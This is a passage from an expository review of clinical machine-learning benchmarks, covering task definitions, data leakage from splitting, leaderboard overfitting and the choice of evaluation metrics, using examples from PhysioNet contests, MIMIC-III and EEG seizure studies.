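The first network's score varied by 0.07 between databases, but the two networks differed by 0.10 to 0.20 on the same database. They also received differently prepared data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the preprocessing. Models and preprocessing often change together in practice, so it is hard to test whether something matters "more than the type of model".

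Scores can also change without changing the models' ranking. If a looser exclusion rule raises every model's AUROC by 0.05, the same model still ranks first. The YAIB result is therefore only weak evidence that a benchmark with one fixed cohort will rank the wrong model first.

### Raw waveforms in three care settings

These benchmarks mostly use charted values such as hourly heart rates. Actionwave's 20 tasks span three care settings and use raw signals from bedside monitors instead.

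| Setting and source | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Intensive care (MIMIC-III) | Acute deterioration, death, need for more breathing support, circulatory failure, response to fluids, kidney injury, coming off the ventilator, sepsis |
| Operating room (VitalDB) | Low blood pressure, accelerating fall in blood pressure, low oxygen, low body temperature, mismatch between carbon dioxide in blood and breath, sudden fall in exhaled carbon dioxide, joint rise in heart rate and blood pressure, light anaesthesia |
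| Emergency department (MC-MED) | Worsening vital signs, high potassium, lactate that stays high, severe anaemia |

The definitions are precise. For example, low blood pressure during surgery means a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least two continuous minutes, after five stable minutes at or above 65. In the light anaesthesia task, the model has to identify the patient's current state without access to the brain signals that define it. Peng and colleagues report this task separately because it is the only one that is not a forecast.

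To test how much history a model needs, they kept the prediction times, patients and labels the same and changed only $W$. These are the AUROCs:

| Task | Shorter history | Longer history |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, average of eight tasks | 0.606 (10 minutes) | 0.609 (60 minutes) |
| Need for more breathing support | 0.575 (10 minutes) | 0.593 (60 minutes) |
| Low blood pressure in surgery | 0.689 (5 minutes) | 0.727 (60 minutes) |
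| Low oxygen in surgery | 0.635 (5 minutes) | 0.625 (60 minutes) |
| Emergency department, average of four tasks | 0.578 (10 minutes) | 0.567 (15 minutes) |
| Lactate that stays high | 0.502 (10 minutes) | 0.577 (15 minutes) |

Using more history improved predictions for some tasks and worsened them for others, but the averages do not show this. In the emergency department, lactate predictions improved when the history grew from 10 to 15 minutes, while predictions for the other three tasks got worse. Peng and colleagues suggest that lactate depends on metabolism and treatment over hours, so a few minutes of heartbeat and breathing data contain little information about it. A benchmark that used the same history length for all 20 tasks would favour some of them.

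Longer warning times often made prediction harder, as one would expect, but not always. For low blood pressure in surgery, the AUROC fell from 0.791 with five minutes' warning to 0.611 with an hour's, then rose to 0.650 at 75 minutes. For the joint rise in heart rate and blood pressure, the AUROC increased from 0.603 at 45 minutes to 0.750 at 75.

The more distant future is unlikely to be easier to predict. When $G$ grows, the outcome window moves later, so different events fall inside it and different patients are eligible. Peng and colleagues think that the window for the joint rise had moved into a later phase of the operation, when the surgery stimulates the patient differently. A similar problem appears in the severe anaemia task, where the AUPRC rose from 0.047 to 0.200 when the gap went from zero to 60 minutes, although the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.556 to 0.544. Peng and colleagues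 warn that readers have to take into account how the share of positive cases changes with the gap.

Most of these AUROCs are well below the 0.8 to 0.9 that papers often report. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the restricted inputs and the required warning times. Two tasks from MIMIC-III show how large the difference can be. Harutyunyan and colleagues' best model predicted death in the next 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.91, using all the values charted so far. Actionwave's models predicted death in a 24-hour window that started six hours later, using at most an hour of waveforms, and scored about 0.52, barely better than chance. The patients, the inputs and the gap before the prediction window all differ, so comparing the two AUROCs doesn't show whose models are better. A reader who saw only "death within 24 hours, MIMIC-III" in both abstracts could easily think the results were comparable.

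### Easy to compute, but useful to whom?

A critic can object that benchmark builders choose outcomes that a computer can extract from old records, and that these outcomes are often not what clinicians need to know. The benchmarks themselves contain good evidence for this.

Harutyunyan and colleagues define decompensation as death within 24 hours, and note that most objective evaluations of hospital early-warning scores also use death within a fixed period. But if a patient collapses and a doctor saves her, the label is negative, so an alarm before the collapse counts as a false positive. The length-of-stay task has a similar flaw. A stay ends when the patient is discharged or dies, so "six hours left" can be the right answer both for a patient about to go home and for one about to die. A doctor would need to distinguish between these patients, though a manager planning beds might not.

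A model with a high score can also give its warnings at unhelpful times. Harutyunyan and colleagues plotted the hourly predictions of their model, which scored 0.91, for 100 patients who died. The model often predicted death days in advance, but for many patients it did so only in the last few hours, and for a few it gave no strong warning even in the final hour.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their tasks. They describe predicting death as a way to compare models and measure severity, not as a "stand-alone paging rule". Their fluid task measures whether blood pressure rose after staff gave fluid, which they call a proxy for fluid responsiveness. Two of their emergency tasks, on potassium and anaemia, include only patients for whom someone had already ordered the blood test, so the model can't find patients whom nobody thought to test.

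Waveform-only tasks are also artificial, since doctors can read the rest of the record. In intensive care, models that used only the rest of the record averaged an AUROC of 0.632, compared with 0.606 for waveforms alone. Waveforms did better for circulatory failure (0.688 versus 0.662), and combining both sources gave the best average in surgery, so waveforms do improve prediction for some tasks.

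Harutyunyan and colleagues defend their benchmark by arguing that public benchmarks speed up progress and let newcomers start without negotiating for data or recruiting medical experts. Their example is image recognition, where the winning error rate in a shared contest fell from 28% to 3% between 2010 and 2016. They also chose their tasks from a published list of uses for hospital data rather than taking whatever was easiest to extract. The YAIB team accepts that any choice of tasks is partly arbitrary. It developed its tasks with clinicians, made others easy to add, and says models still need clinical validation. Peng and colleagues, who also built a benchmark, advise researchers to set the warning gap before comparing models and to match it to the time the intended treatment requires.

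These replies work well if the purpose is to find out which methods learn best from messy hospital data. An imperfect outcome can still separate a good method from a bad one, provided that every team uses the same outcome. The replies work less well when a team presents a high benchmark score as a reason to install a model. Someone then has to name the decision that the alarm is meant to change and check that $T$, $G$ and the label fit that decision. An easily extracted outcome, such as death within 24 hours, often will not fit.

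## Splitting the data and guarding the test set

After defining the task, benchmark builders split the records into three sets. Developers fit a model on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and measure the final version on the test set. The test score predicts how the model will perform in practice only if the test records are as new to the model as its future patients will be. Leakage is information that reaches a model in development or testing but would be unavailable in real use, and it usually makes the score too high.

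### What each split tests

| Split | What the test set contains | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random windows | Other moments from recordings the model has already seen | How well the model fills in a known recording, which hardly anyone needs |
| Earlier and later parts of one patient's recording | The same patient, later on | How well a personal model works for its owner |
| By patient | New people from the same hospitals and years | Use on the hospital's other patients |
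| By calendar year | Patients who came later | Use next year |
| By hospital | Patients from somewhere new | Use at a hospital that supplied no training data |

The right split depends on how people will use the model. A seizure-warning implant can be trained on its owner's first months of data and then has to predict the same person's later seizures, so testing it on other people would be needlessly hard. A sepsis model that a hospital buys from outside needs to be tested on hospitals that weren't in the training data. Results can differ a good deal between splits even within one hospital. For example, Nestor and colleagues' random forest scored higher when they shuffled the years together than when they tested it on each new year.

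The guide *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) includes an artificial example with 30 people and 20 short stretches of EEG-like signal from each. Ten-fold cross-validation divides the 600 stretches into ten parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine. If the analyst shuffles the stretches first, each part contains 60 of them, usually from all 30 people, so the model is trained on data from nearly everyone it is tested on. Leave-one-subject-out testing holds back all 20 stretches from one person and repeats this for each of the 30. The guide recommends reporting the resulting 30 accuracies, because a single pooled figure hides the people for whom the model fails.

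Splitting the data by patient can still overestimate how well a model will do at a new hospital. *Predicting Future Cognitive Impairment Using Whole-Night Sleep-Derived Outcomes* (Ehrlich, Bäcker and colleagues) trained a neural network on raw signals for PhysioNet's 2026 sleep contest. It scored 0.804 on patients held out at random, but only 0.612 at a hospital whose data the organisers had hidden. When the team held out one training hospital at a time, the same design scored 0.634, much closer to its score at the hidden hospital. With only three training hospitals, this test is still crude. *Multimodal PSG-Based Prediction of Cognitive Impairment Using an Interpretable XGBoost Framework* (Romagnoli, Cajal and colleagues) compared two programs, and the one that did better across the training hospitals did worse at the hidden one.

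### Near-copies on both sides

Random splitting does the most damage when windows overlap. Suppose a team cuts a recording into 30-second windows that start every 15 seconds. Each window shares its first half with the previous window and its second half with the next. If the team then puts a random 80% of the windows in the training set and the rest in the test set, most test windows will share data with a training window.

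Both neighbours of a test window are in the training set with probability $0.8^2 = 64\%$, in which case the model has trained on every sample of that window, in two pieces. The probability that neither neighbour is in the training set is $0.2^2 = 4\%$, so 96% of the test windows share at least half their signal with the training data.

*CoupleFlow* (2026), which tries to tell from a listener's EEG which of two speakers that person is attending to, reports that its team's earlier programs used a random five-fold split of windows with 50% overlap. One of the data sets, NJU, had no measurable link in time between the brain signal and the speech. Programs still scored well on it when each trial supplied both training and test windows, and *CoupleFlow* concludes that this accuracy can only have come from the split.

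Removing the overlap between windows is not enough, because stretches recorded close together share slow drifts, changes in electrode contact and the background state of the brain (*Best Practices in EEG Analysis*, 2026). If the label is a disease, every window from one patient also has the same label, so a model can predict the label by identifying the patient, without learning anything about the disease. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, tested for this with one data set on Alzheimer's disease and one on seizures. In both, splitting by window strongly overestimated how well the networks would do on new people.

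The largest reported gap comes from heart recordings. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) tests one published neural network in two ways on the MIT-BIH collection, the hand-labelled heartbeats that started PhysioNet. Recall is the share of beats of a given type that the network finds.

| Type of beat | Recall, beats split at random | Recall, patients kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Supraventricular (starting above the main pumping chambers) | 90.0% | 9.7% |
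| Fusion (a normal and an abnormal beat merging) | 87.5% | 0.5% |

Leakage probably explains only part of the result in the second row. Two patients supply most of the fusion beats in MIT-BIH, and the standard patient split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set. The network therefore has to learn to recognize fusion beats from essentially one person and find them in another, which would be hard for any method. The random split hides this shortage of patients as well as leaking.

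Other studies found smaller losses. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* used recordings from 121 children. Models based on hand-chosen frequency measures lost more than 24 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers split the data by child instead of by segment. *Randomized data splitting leads to inflated performance for seizure forecasting algorithms* reports the same problem with five-second segments from CHB-MIT, where random splitting is the most common choice.

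But the effect can also be close to zero. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of optical brain recordings, compares splitting each person's trials at random with splitting them into consecutive blocks. Accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on average with the blocks, or 0.3 points lower if two tasks are left out, and the same method came first either way. Both splits test the model on people whose data it was also trained on, so the comparison measures only the leak between neighbouring moments, not the larger leak that occurs when the model uses patterns specific to a patient.

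### Other routes, and how to spot them

| Route | Example | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of one recording on both sides | Overlapping EEG windows | The score collapses when the team holds out whole recordings |
| One person under two numbers | Hospital admissions treated as separate people | Training and test records share sex, birth year and medical history |
| Choosing or scaling variables on all the data | Picking the 200 best variables and then splitting | The program still beats chance after someone shuffles the labels |
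| Information from after the prediction | Billing codes dated to the moment of arrival | One variable does most of the work |
| Patients who already have the outcome | People with dementia in a dementia forecast | Diagnosis dates that precede the prediction |
| Traces of how curators assembled the data | Record-creation time | A model given only administrative fields beats chance |
| Pretraining on the test hospitals | A general sleep model trained on many collections | Often none in the entrant's own code |
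| Repeated testing | Hundreds of entries scored on one test set | The public score is higher than the final one |

The third route is easy to take by accident because many programs prepare the whole data set before splitting it. Repeating every fitted step inside each fold avoids this. Cha, Choi and Cho did so for the 2026 sleep contest in *Fusion of Age-Residualized Engineered Sleep Features with Raw EEG*. Each time they held out a hospital, they recomputed the scaling, the age adjustment and the choice of variables using only the other two. This left them with less data for training. Of the 6,600 training recordings, 498 came from people who later received a diagnosis, and holding out the largest hospital left only 164 of those to learn from.

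The fifth route was in the contest's own files. After getting much worse results than a teammate, Buchakchiyskiy (2026), in *Different dataset versions exist on Kaggle?*, found two versions of the first training set, one with 780 recordings and one with 622. The organisers replied that they had removed patients who were diagnosed before or shortly after their sleep study. A model trained on the first version could have scored well by recognising existing dementia. The organisers made the correction before scoring any entries, but Buchakchiyskiy could find no announcement of it, so two teams could have reported results on "the training set" without knowing that they had used different versions.

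Xu's *Site-Aware Stacking for Cross-Center Cognitive Risk Modeling From Overnight Polysomnography* describes a contest entry that used the time each database record was created as one of its predictors. Xu warns that this field may reflect how the collection grew or how hospitals recorded their patients, and wants it tested separately before anyone uses the model at a new site.

The contest's labelling rule suggests one way the field could help, if it roughly tracks the date of the sleep study. A patient counts as positive if the first diagnosis comes one to six years after the study, but as negative only after at least six years of follow-up without one. Suppose a hospital's records end in 2025. Patients studied there in 2022 and diagnosed in 2024 are positive, but those who stayed well have only three years of follow-up, so the contest leaves them out. Every labelled patient from 2022 is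 then positive, and a model could do well just by assigning higher risk to recent records. Shifting dates by up to a year would blur this pattern but not remove it. The pattern would be no help in a real clinic, where every new patient has a recent record.

Pretraining is harder to police because a team often starts from a model that has already learned general features from a large collection that may include the test hospital. In *Using full HSP dataset for pretraining*, Böhi (2026) asked the organisers in March about pretraining on the larger Human Sleep Project, the source of the contest's data, and proposed leaving out both hidden hospitals. The organisers agreed that this was within the rules. They had also taken the hidden hospitals' data offline for the length of the contest.

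That precaution works for new downloads from the Human Sleep Project, but not for models that others had already trained on other collections. Zhou, Xie and colleagues built their entry on SleepFM (*Integrating Sleep Foundation Model Representations and Digital Biomarkers*). Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) had trained that model partly on recordings from Stanford's sleep clinic (*A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*), and Stanford is one of the five institutions in the contest. Zhou and colleagues do not discuss the possible overlap, and they could not easily have ruled it out because the organisers replaced the institutions' names with codes to protect patients.

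There is no sign that this helped them. Their entry scored 0.626 at the hidden validation hospital, well below Cha and colleagues' 0.736. But if Stanford was one of the hidden hospitals, the score doesn't show how the model would perform at an entirely new one.

### The cost of testing again and again

Even a perfectly separated test set wears out with use. Suppose it has 100 patients with the outcome and 900 without, and a model's true AUROC is 0.80. Hanley's formula, which gave the uncertainty for small ICU test sets, puts the standard error at about 0.027. Now suppose that 500 entries are all exactly this good. Luck alone will spread their scores out, and the leaderboard will put the luckiest on top. Its expected score is roughly

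$$0.80 + m_k \times SE \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Here $k$ is the number of entries, and $m_k$ is the expected value of the largest of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 500 draws, $m_k$ is about 3.04. The correlation $\rho$ measures how closely the luck of any two entries is linked.

If the entries are independent, $\rho = 0$ and the best score is about $3.04 \times 0.027 \approx 0.08$ too high. A model with a true AUROC of 0.80 would rank first with a score of 0.88. But all the entries are tested on the same patients, and most use similar methods, so they usually get the same patients wrong. With $\rho = 0.9$, most of the luck is shared and doesn't affect the ranking. The last factor is then $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$, and the expected excess falls to about 0.026.

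| Entries, all equally good | Expected excess of the best score, independent | With correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.047 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.068 | 0.022 |
| 500 | 0.083 | 0.026 |

A good model will still look good with an excess of 0.026, but an excess that size can easily decide which team wins. The PhysioNet Challenge organisers seem to agree. Their *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for the 2025 Challenge* describes the top five to ten teams as often comparable, and puts more weight on the variety of methods than on any single winner. The best remedy is a larger test set. Ten times as many patients would cut every figure in the table by about two-thirds.

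In practice, entrants use each score to adjust their next entry. The table leaves out this effect, which can make leaderboard scores much more misleading. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no medical data. The attacker submits random yes-or-no guesses for every patient, keeps the sets of guesses that scored above 50%, reverses the others, and takes a majority vote. With 1,000 patients and 500 submissions, the vote would be right for about 71% of the patients on the leaderboard but only half of new patients.

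Few entrants would do this on purpose, but a team that keeps only the changes that raise its score is doing something similar.

### Leaderboards that reveal less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, publishes a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by more than a fixed step. Suppose the step is 0.01 and the team's best score is 0.74. Entries that score 0.743 or 0.70 both leave the leaderboard at 0.74, while one that scores 0.752 moves it to 0.75, rounded to the nearest step. The team can no longer tell small gains from losses, so it can't pick out hundreds of entries that scored slightly better by chance and combine them. A second version calculates the step from the statistical uncertainty in the difference between the new entry and the previous best.

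Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, protect the test data in another way. The analyst has a training set and asks questions, such as how accurate a certain model is, through a program that also holds the hidden data. The program works as follows:

1. It computes the answer on both the training set and the hidden set.
2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns almost nothing about the hidden patients.
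3. If they differ by more, the analyst has overfitted. The program returns the hidden answer with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the hidden set is spent.

Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on simulated data with random labels, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. When an analyst repeatedly used an ordinary holdout set to choose variables, the reported accuracy rose above 60%. With the reusable holdout, it stayed near 50%.

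Both methods suit large data sets better than clinical ones. Ignoring constants, Blum and Hardt guarantee that the Ladder's error is at most about $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ entries and $n$ patients. For 500 entries and 1,000 patients this is 0.24, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.027 takes about a million patients. The Ladder may well do much better than this in practice, but an organiser with 100 positive patients can't rely on the guarantee.

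Ordinary leaderboards have also produced less overfitting than the theory would suggest. Kaggle contests usually score entries on a public part of the test data during the contest and on a private part once at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in more than a hundred contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting. The exceptions tended to have small test sets, or public and private parts that were not split at random.

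Correlation between entries probably explains some of this, since chance affects similar methods in much the same way. The finding is reassuring for clinical contests with many thousands of test patients, but less so for those with a hundred seizures or deaths, which resemble the exceptions. It also concerns only the reuse of a test set. A model can do well on Kaggle's private test set and still fail at another hospital, because the public and private test patients normally come from the same source.

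### How PhysioNet runs a contest

PhysioNet's annual competitions rely on simpler protections. The organisers keep the test data, limit the number of tries, and change hospitals for the final test. This is the design of the 2026 sleep contest:

| Part | Hospital code | Recordings | What teams received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | S0001, I0006 and I0002 | 5,139 + 1,142 + 319 = 6,600 | Signals and outcomes |
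| Validation | I0004 | Hidden | A score for each working entry, up to 15 per team |
| Test | I0007 | Hidden | One score per team, after the contest |

Teams could also use a smaller training set of 1,103 recordings, and they received ten sample recordings from each hidden hospital. The procedure, according to PhysioNet and PhysioNet Challenge's *Submission instructions for the 2026 Challenge*, went like this:

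1. A team put its code in a private online repository, with a file listing the exact software versions it needed, and gave the organisers access. The code had to include the training program as well as the finished model's instructions.
2. The organisers built a container from these files, like those in the DREAM contest, and trained the model themselves on the public training data.
3. They ran the trained model on the validation hospital with their own copy of the run script, ignoring any changes the team had made to it, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. They aimed to do this within 72 hours.
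4. Each team had up to five scored entries in a trial phase from February to April, and up to ten in the official phase from June to August. Entries that crashed did not count.
5. At the end, each team chose one entry. The organisers trained it again and ran it once on the test hospital.

Since the organisers do the training, a team can't submit a model that it fitted on data nobody else has seen and claim that its code produced it. The organisers also check whether the code learns. They may change the labels, delete one class of patients, or shrink the training set to 15% of its size. If the retrained model then scores almost the same as before, it can't have been learning from the training data.

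The leaderboard gives exact scores, so a team can still tune its model to the validation hospital. Ehrlich and colleagues started holding out whole hospitals because they had seen their first version do badly at that hospital. This was sensible, but it meant the second version's validation score was no longer a fully independent test. The final score would be fully independent, because the test patients come from a different hospital, and no one has received feedback on results there.

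The 2019 sepsis contest had the same limits of five and ten entries. The organisers released records from 40,336 patients at hospitals A and B, and hid those of 24,819 patients from A, B and a third hospital, C. During the contest, teams saw scores only from hospital A, where they already had training data, so they had no warning that their programs might fail at hospital C, as many did. The 2026 teams got that warning from I0004, but they could also tune their programs to it.

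Entry limits work only if no group enters under several team names. In 2019 Reyna and colleagues noticed that entries from apparently separate teams had received exactly the same score. When questioned, the teams either did not reply or denied working together. The organisers then compared email addresses, team names and repository accounts, found several prohibited collaborations, and disqualified teams. A group with three team names gets 30 official entries instead of 10. By the formula above, this increases the expected benefit from luck by only about a third, but it triples the feedback the group can use for tuning. The check probably caught only careless groups, since small changes to each copied entry would have produced different scores.

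Reyna and colleagues had another reason to want independent entries. They often combine the best ones into a joint model after the contest, and copies of the same program would look like independent agreement. The 2026 rules therefore limited each research group to one team and barred anyone from the organisers' own departments. Although the contest is meant to promote open science, the rules also forbade teams to publish their methods or code while it ran, which was about seven months. The organisers publish the working code afterwards.

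### What still went wrong

A container ensures that code can be run again, but it doesn't necessarily show what the code did in an earlier run. Xu's program trained several groups of models one after another and saved a usable model after each, in case the organisers' time limit cut it short. It scored 0.748 at the validation hospital. The organisers returned the scores but neither the fitted model nor the training log, so Xu can't say whether that score came from the full combination or an earlier save. For the same reason, it is unknown whether record-creation time contributed. Rerunning the code might not answer these questions, because the program could stop at a different point on a slower computer and produce a different model.

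Xu also found a bug that was not apparent from the score. The program used eight measures of heart rhythm in training, but looked for them under the wrong names when making predictions, and filled in 0.5 for every patient. A constant could not affect how the program ranked patients, so the AUROC looked respectable, but the constant could still have changed which patients the program flagged. A log and a copy of the trained model, returned with each score, would have settled the first question and made the bug easier to notice.

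In 2019, only 430 of the 853 official entries could be scored, from 88 of the 104 teams. In March 2026 the organisers were still warning that "most first attempts fail for mundane reasons" (PhysioNet Challenge (2026)). Entrants had a template, a forum and a strong incentive to make their code work, so code that nobody has tried to run on a second computer is likely to fail at least as often.

The contest's definitions also changed between the trial and official phases. In February the task was to predict a diagnosis three to seven years after the sleep study. When the official phase opened in June, the PhysioNet Challenge changed the window to one to six years and announced new criteria for patients, new training, validation and test sets, and new scores that take age into account. The trial phase exists to find such problems, and fixing a bad label is much better than keeping it, but scores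 from the two phases are not comparable. PhysioNet's conference abstract gives the older window.

The organisers are strict about the term "test set". After the 2025 contest, they refused to publish papers that treated a "local" score as the final one, and told teams not to describe a "local test set" (PhysioNet Challenge (2025)). In the same announcement, they promised teams "another shot at the test set" for improved methods, in a special journal issue. By then the teams had seen their test scores and had heard at the conference which approaches did well on the hidden patients. A second round can show whether the lessons from the first were useful, but its winners will have benefited somewhat from earlier results on the test set, so a fair comparison with the first round would need new patients.

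## Choosing a score that matches clinical use

The organisers' choice of score can decide who wins, even when every team predicts the same outcome for the same hidden patients. Most organisers use the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, but a nurse who hears an alarm needs to know how likely the alarm is to be right.

### Most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose 2% of a hospital's 10,000 patients develop sepsis. A model raises an alarm for 80% of the patients who develop sepsis (its sensitivity) and no alarm for 95% of those who don't (its specificity).

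| | Develop sepsis | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| No alarm | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 alarms, about one in four, are correct. This share is called the precision. With prevalence $p$, sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$, it is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{Se \cdot p}{Se \cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p)} = \frac{0.016}{0.016+0.049} \approx 0.25$$

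If 20% of patients developed sepsis, four out of five alarms from the same model would be correct. Its AUROC would be the same at either prevalence, because the curve plots only sensitivity and specificity, and neither depends on how common sepsis is. For half the alarms to be correct at 2% prevalence, the model would need a specificity of about 98.4%. Only a small part of the curve, at its left edge, meets that condition, but the AUROC averages over the whole curve, including thresholds that would set off alarms for half the patients.

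### Precision, ranking and honest probabilities

The AUPRC uses precision where the AUROC uses specificity, so false alarms count for more when the outcome is rare. The two scores can rank the same models differently.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Places of the two who fall ill | 1st and 7th | 3rd and 4th |
| AUROC | 11/16 = 0.69 | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| AUPRC | (1/1 + 2/7)/2 = 0.64 | (1/3 + 2/4)/2 = 0.42 |

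The AUPRC here is the average precision at the ranks of the two patients who fall ill. If staff have time to check only one patient, X is better. If they can check four, Y is better, because its top four include both patients who fall ill and X's include only one.

AUROC and AUPRC can also rank models differently on real records. Keoliya and colleagues compared how well six models predicted which emergency patients would move to the ICU. A small neural network, GPT-2, had the highest AUROC (0.888) but an AUPRC of only 0.54. A random forest came fourth by AUROC (0.868) and first by AUPRC (0.84).

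In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that the AUPRC is not generally superior to the AUROC when outcomes are rare, although Keoliya and colleagues express a common view in calling it typically the most informative single measure for rare events. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues also warn that the AUPRC can unduly favour improvements for groups in which the outcome is more common. It gives most credit for corrections among the patients ranked at highest risk, who come mostly from high-risk groups. Where older patients are at higher risk, a developer who tunes a model to the AUPRC may therefore improve it for them and neglect younger patients. The number of patients staff can check seems a better basis for choosing between the two scores than rarity alone.

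Neither score tests calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the event. Dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the ranking and both scores unchanged, but a clinic that treats everyone above 10% would then treat almost nobody. Calibration alone is not enough either, because a model that gives every patient the average risk is calibrated but can't help anyone decide whom to treat.

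Forecasters often measure the quality of probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, but rare events make almost any forecast look excellent. If a person has a seizure in 1% of hours, forecasting 1% every hour gives a Brier score of 0.0099. The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecast with such a naive one:

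$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the model}}{\text{Brier score of the naive forecast}}$$

Carmo, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) tested three simple models on wristband data from six people using *SeFEF*, a software framework for evaluating seizure forecasts. The hourly forecasts had average Brier scores of 0.01 to 0.02, but their average skill relative to a naive forecast was zero or negative. One model, which used only the times of past seizures, identified risky hours better than the others, but its probabilities were no better than the naive forecast's. The results are weak evidence about which model is best, because there were only six people and some models could not be tested on all of them, but they show that a Brier score can be misleading by itself.

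### Sensitivity against time in warning

A seizure forecast can restrict its user's life, because a person may avoid swimming or driving while a warning is on. Time in warning is the share of the recording during which the warning is on. A warning that is on at random 46% of the time will catch about 46% of seizures, so sensitivity, the share of seizures caught, is evidence of prediction only when it exceeds the time in warning. Carmo and colleagues plot sensitivity against time in warning as the alarm threshold varies. Random warnings fall on the diagonal, which has an area of 0.5 under it.

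*Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting* (2026) compares its model with random alarms, using the formula that Maiwald and colleagues had applied to the early claims. The model predicted 69 of 100 seizures in 20 patients, with 1.24 false alarms an hour. Random alarms at each patient's false-alarm rate, each counting for half an hour, would be expected to catch 42.6. If the random predictor is a fair comparison, a difference this large would occur by chance about three times in a hundred million. But patients would still get about 30 false alarms a day, and hardly anyone would wear such a device. Beating chance shows that the recording contains some information about coming seizures, but a useful warning requires much more than that.

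Many studies don't report enough for readers to make the comparison. *EEG-Based Seizure Prediction Approaches Within Clinically Relevant Pre-seizure Windows* (Alasade, Gehani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies. Four gave no false-alarm rate, and only three reported time in warning. One of the 17, by Segal and colleagues, reduced false alarms from 5.6 to 0.45 an hour, but sensitivity fell from 100% to 55%. If an alarm counts as correct when a seizure follows within an hour, random alarms would catch 99.6% of seizures at the original rate and 36% at the lower one. The original sensitivity was therefore barely better than chance. The 55% may be real prediction, but there were only nine seizures, and the method caught five when chance would catch about three.

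Alasade and colleagues also warn that scores for short segments of EEG can look better than scores for alarms. A model that labels 95% of interictal half-minutes correctly still mislabels 144 of them each day, and each error could set off a false alarm.

### Counting seizures the same way

Programs that detect seizures already under way have a similar problem, since researchers can count hits and misses in several ways. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024) proposes common rules. Under these rules, researchers report results both second by second and by event. In event scoring, any overlap between the program's mark and the experts' mark counts as a detection, and a mark still counts if it falls up to 30 seconds before the seizure or 60 seconds after it. The rules also merge marks less than 90 seconds apart and split marks longer than five minutes.

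| What happens | What the event rules count |
|---|---|
| The program marks a few seconds, ending 20 seconds before the seizure | One detection |
| The program marks only the last second of a two-minute seizure | One detection |
| The program makes two false marks 50 seconds apart | One false alarm |
| The program misses an eight-minute seizure | Two misses |

The rules are tolerant because experts often disagree about exactly when a seizure starts. Dan and colleagues admit that their limits are "somewhat arbitrary if pragmatic", and that a device which triggers treatment might need stricter ones, as the second row shows. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a framework for testing seizure detectors, uses the same rules but reports the delay separately, because a late alarm can use up the time for treatment and still count as a success.

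SzCORE leaves out specificity and accuracy. Its 2025 challenge used 4,360 hours of recordings with 398 seizures. Even if each seizure had lasted two minutes, a program that never detected anything would have been right 99.7% of the time. The challenge instead ranked programs by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, which is high only if both are. Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, report results for 28 programs, including these:

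| Program | F1 | Sensitivity | Precision | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sz Transformer | 32% | 37% | 29% | 1 |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 30% | 58% | 21% | 14 |
| HySEIZa v1 | 24% | 60% | 15% | 13 |
| STORM | 2% | 99% | 1% | 290 |

Sz Transformer won, but a doctor reviewing a recording might be willing to delete 14 false marks a day to find 58% of the seizures instead of 37%. A parent woken by the alarm at night might prefer Sz Transformer. F1 can't show which model suits which user, because it gives sensitivity and precision equal weight for everyone.

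Two teams can follow the same event rules and still get different scores from the same output. The challenge calculated a score for each patient and averaged them, while *RobustSeiz* pools the seizures from all patients before calculating one score. If a program finds all ten of one patient's seizures and misses the only seizure another patient had, its sensitivity is 91% when pooled and 50% when averaged. *RobustSeiz* therefore warns readers not to compare its scores with the challenge's leaderboard.

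### Points for every hour before sepsis

The organisers of the 2019 sepsis contest wanted to reward early alarms, so they scored each hourly yes-or-no prediction. According to PhysioNet (2019), a well-timed alarm added up to 1 point, a missed or late one subtracted up to 2, and a false or very early one subtracted 0.05. Points changed linearly between these limits.

| Hours from the onset of sepsis | Points for "yes" | Points for "no" |
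|---|---|---|
| 13 before | −0.05 | 0 |
| 12 before | 0 | 0 |
| 9 before | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 before | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 before | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| At onset | 0.33 | −1.33 |
| 3 after | 0 | −2.00 |
| Any hour, patient never septic | −0.05 | 0 |

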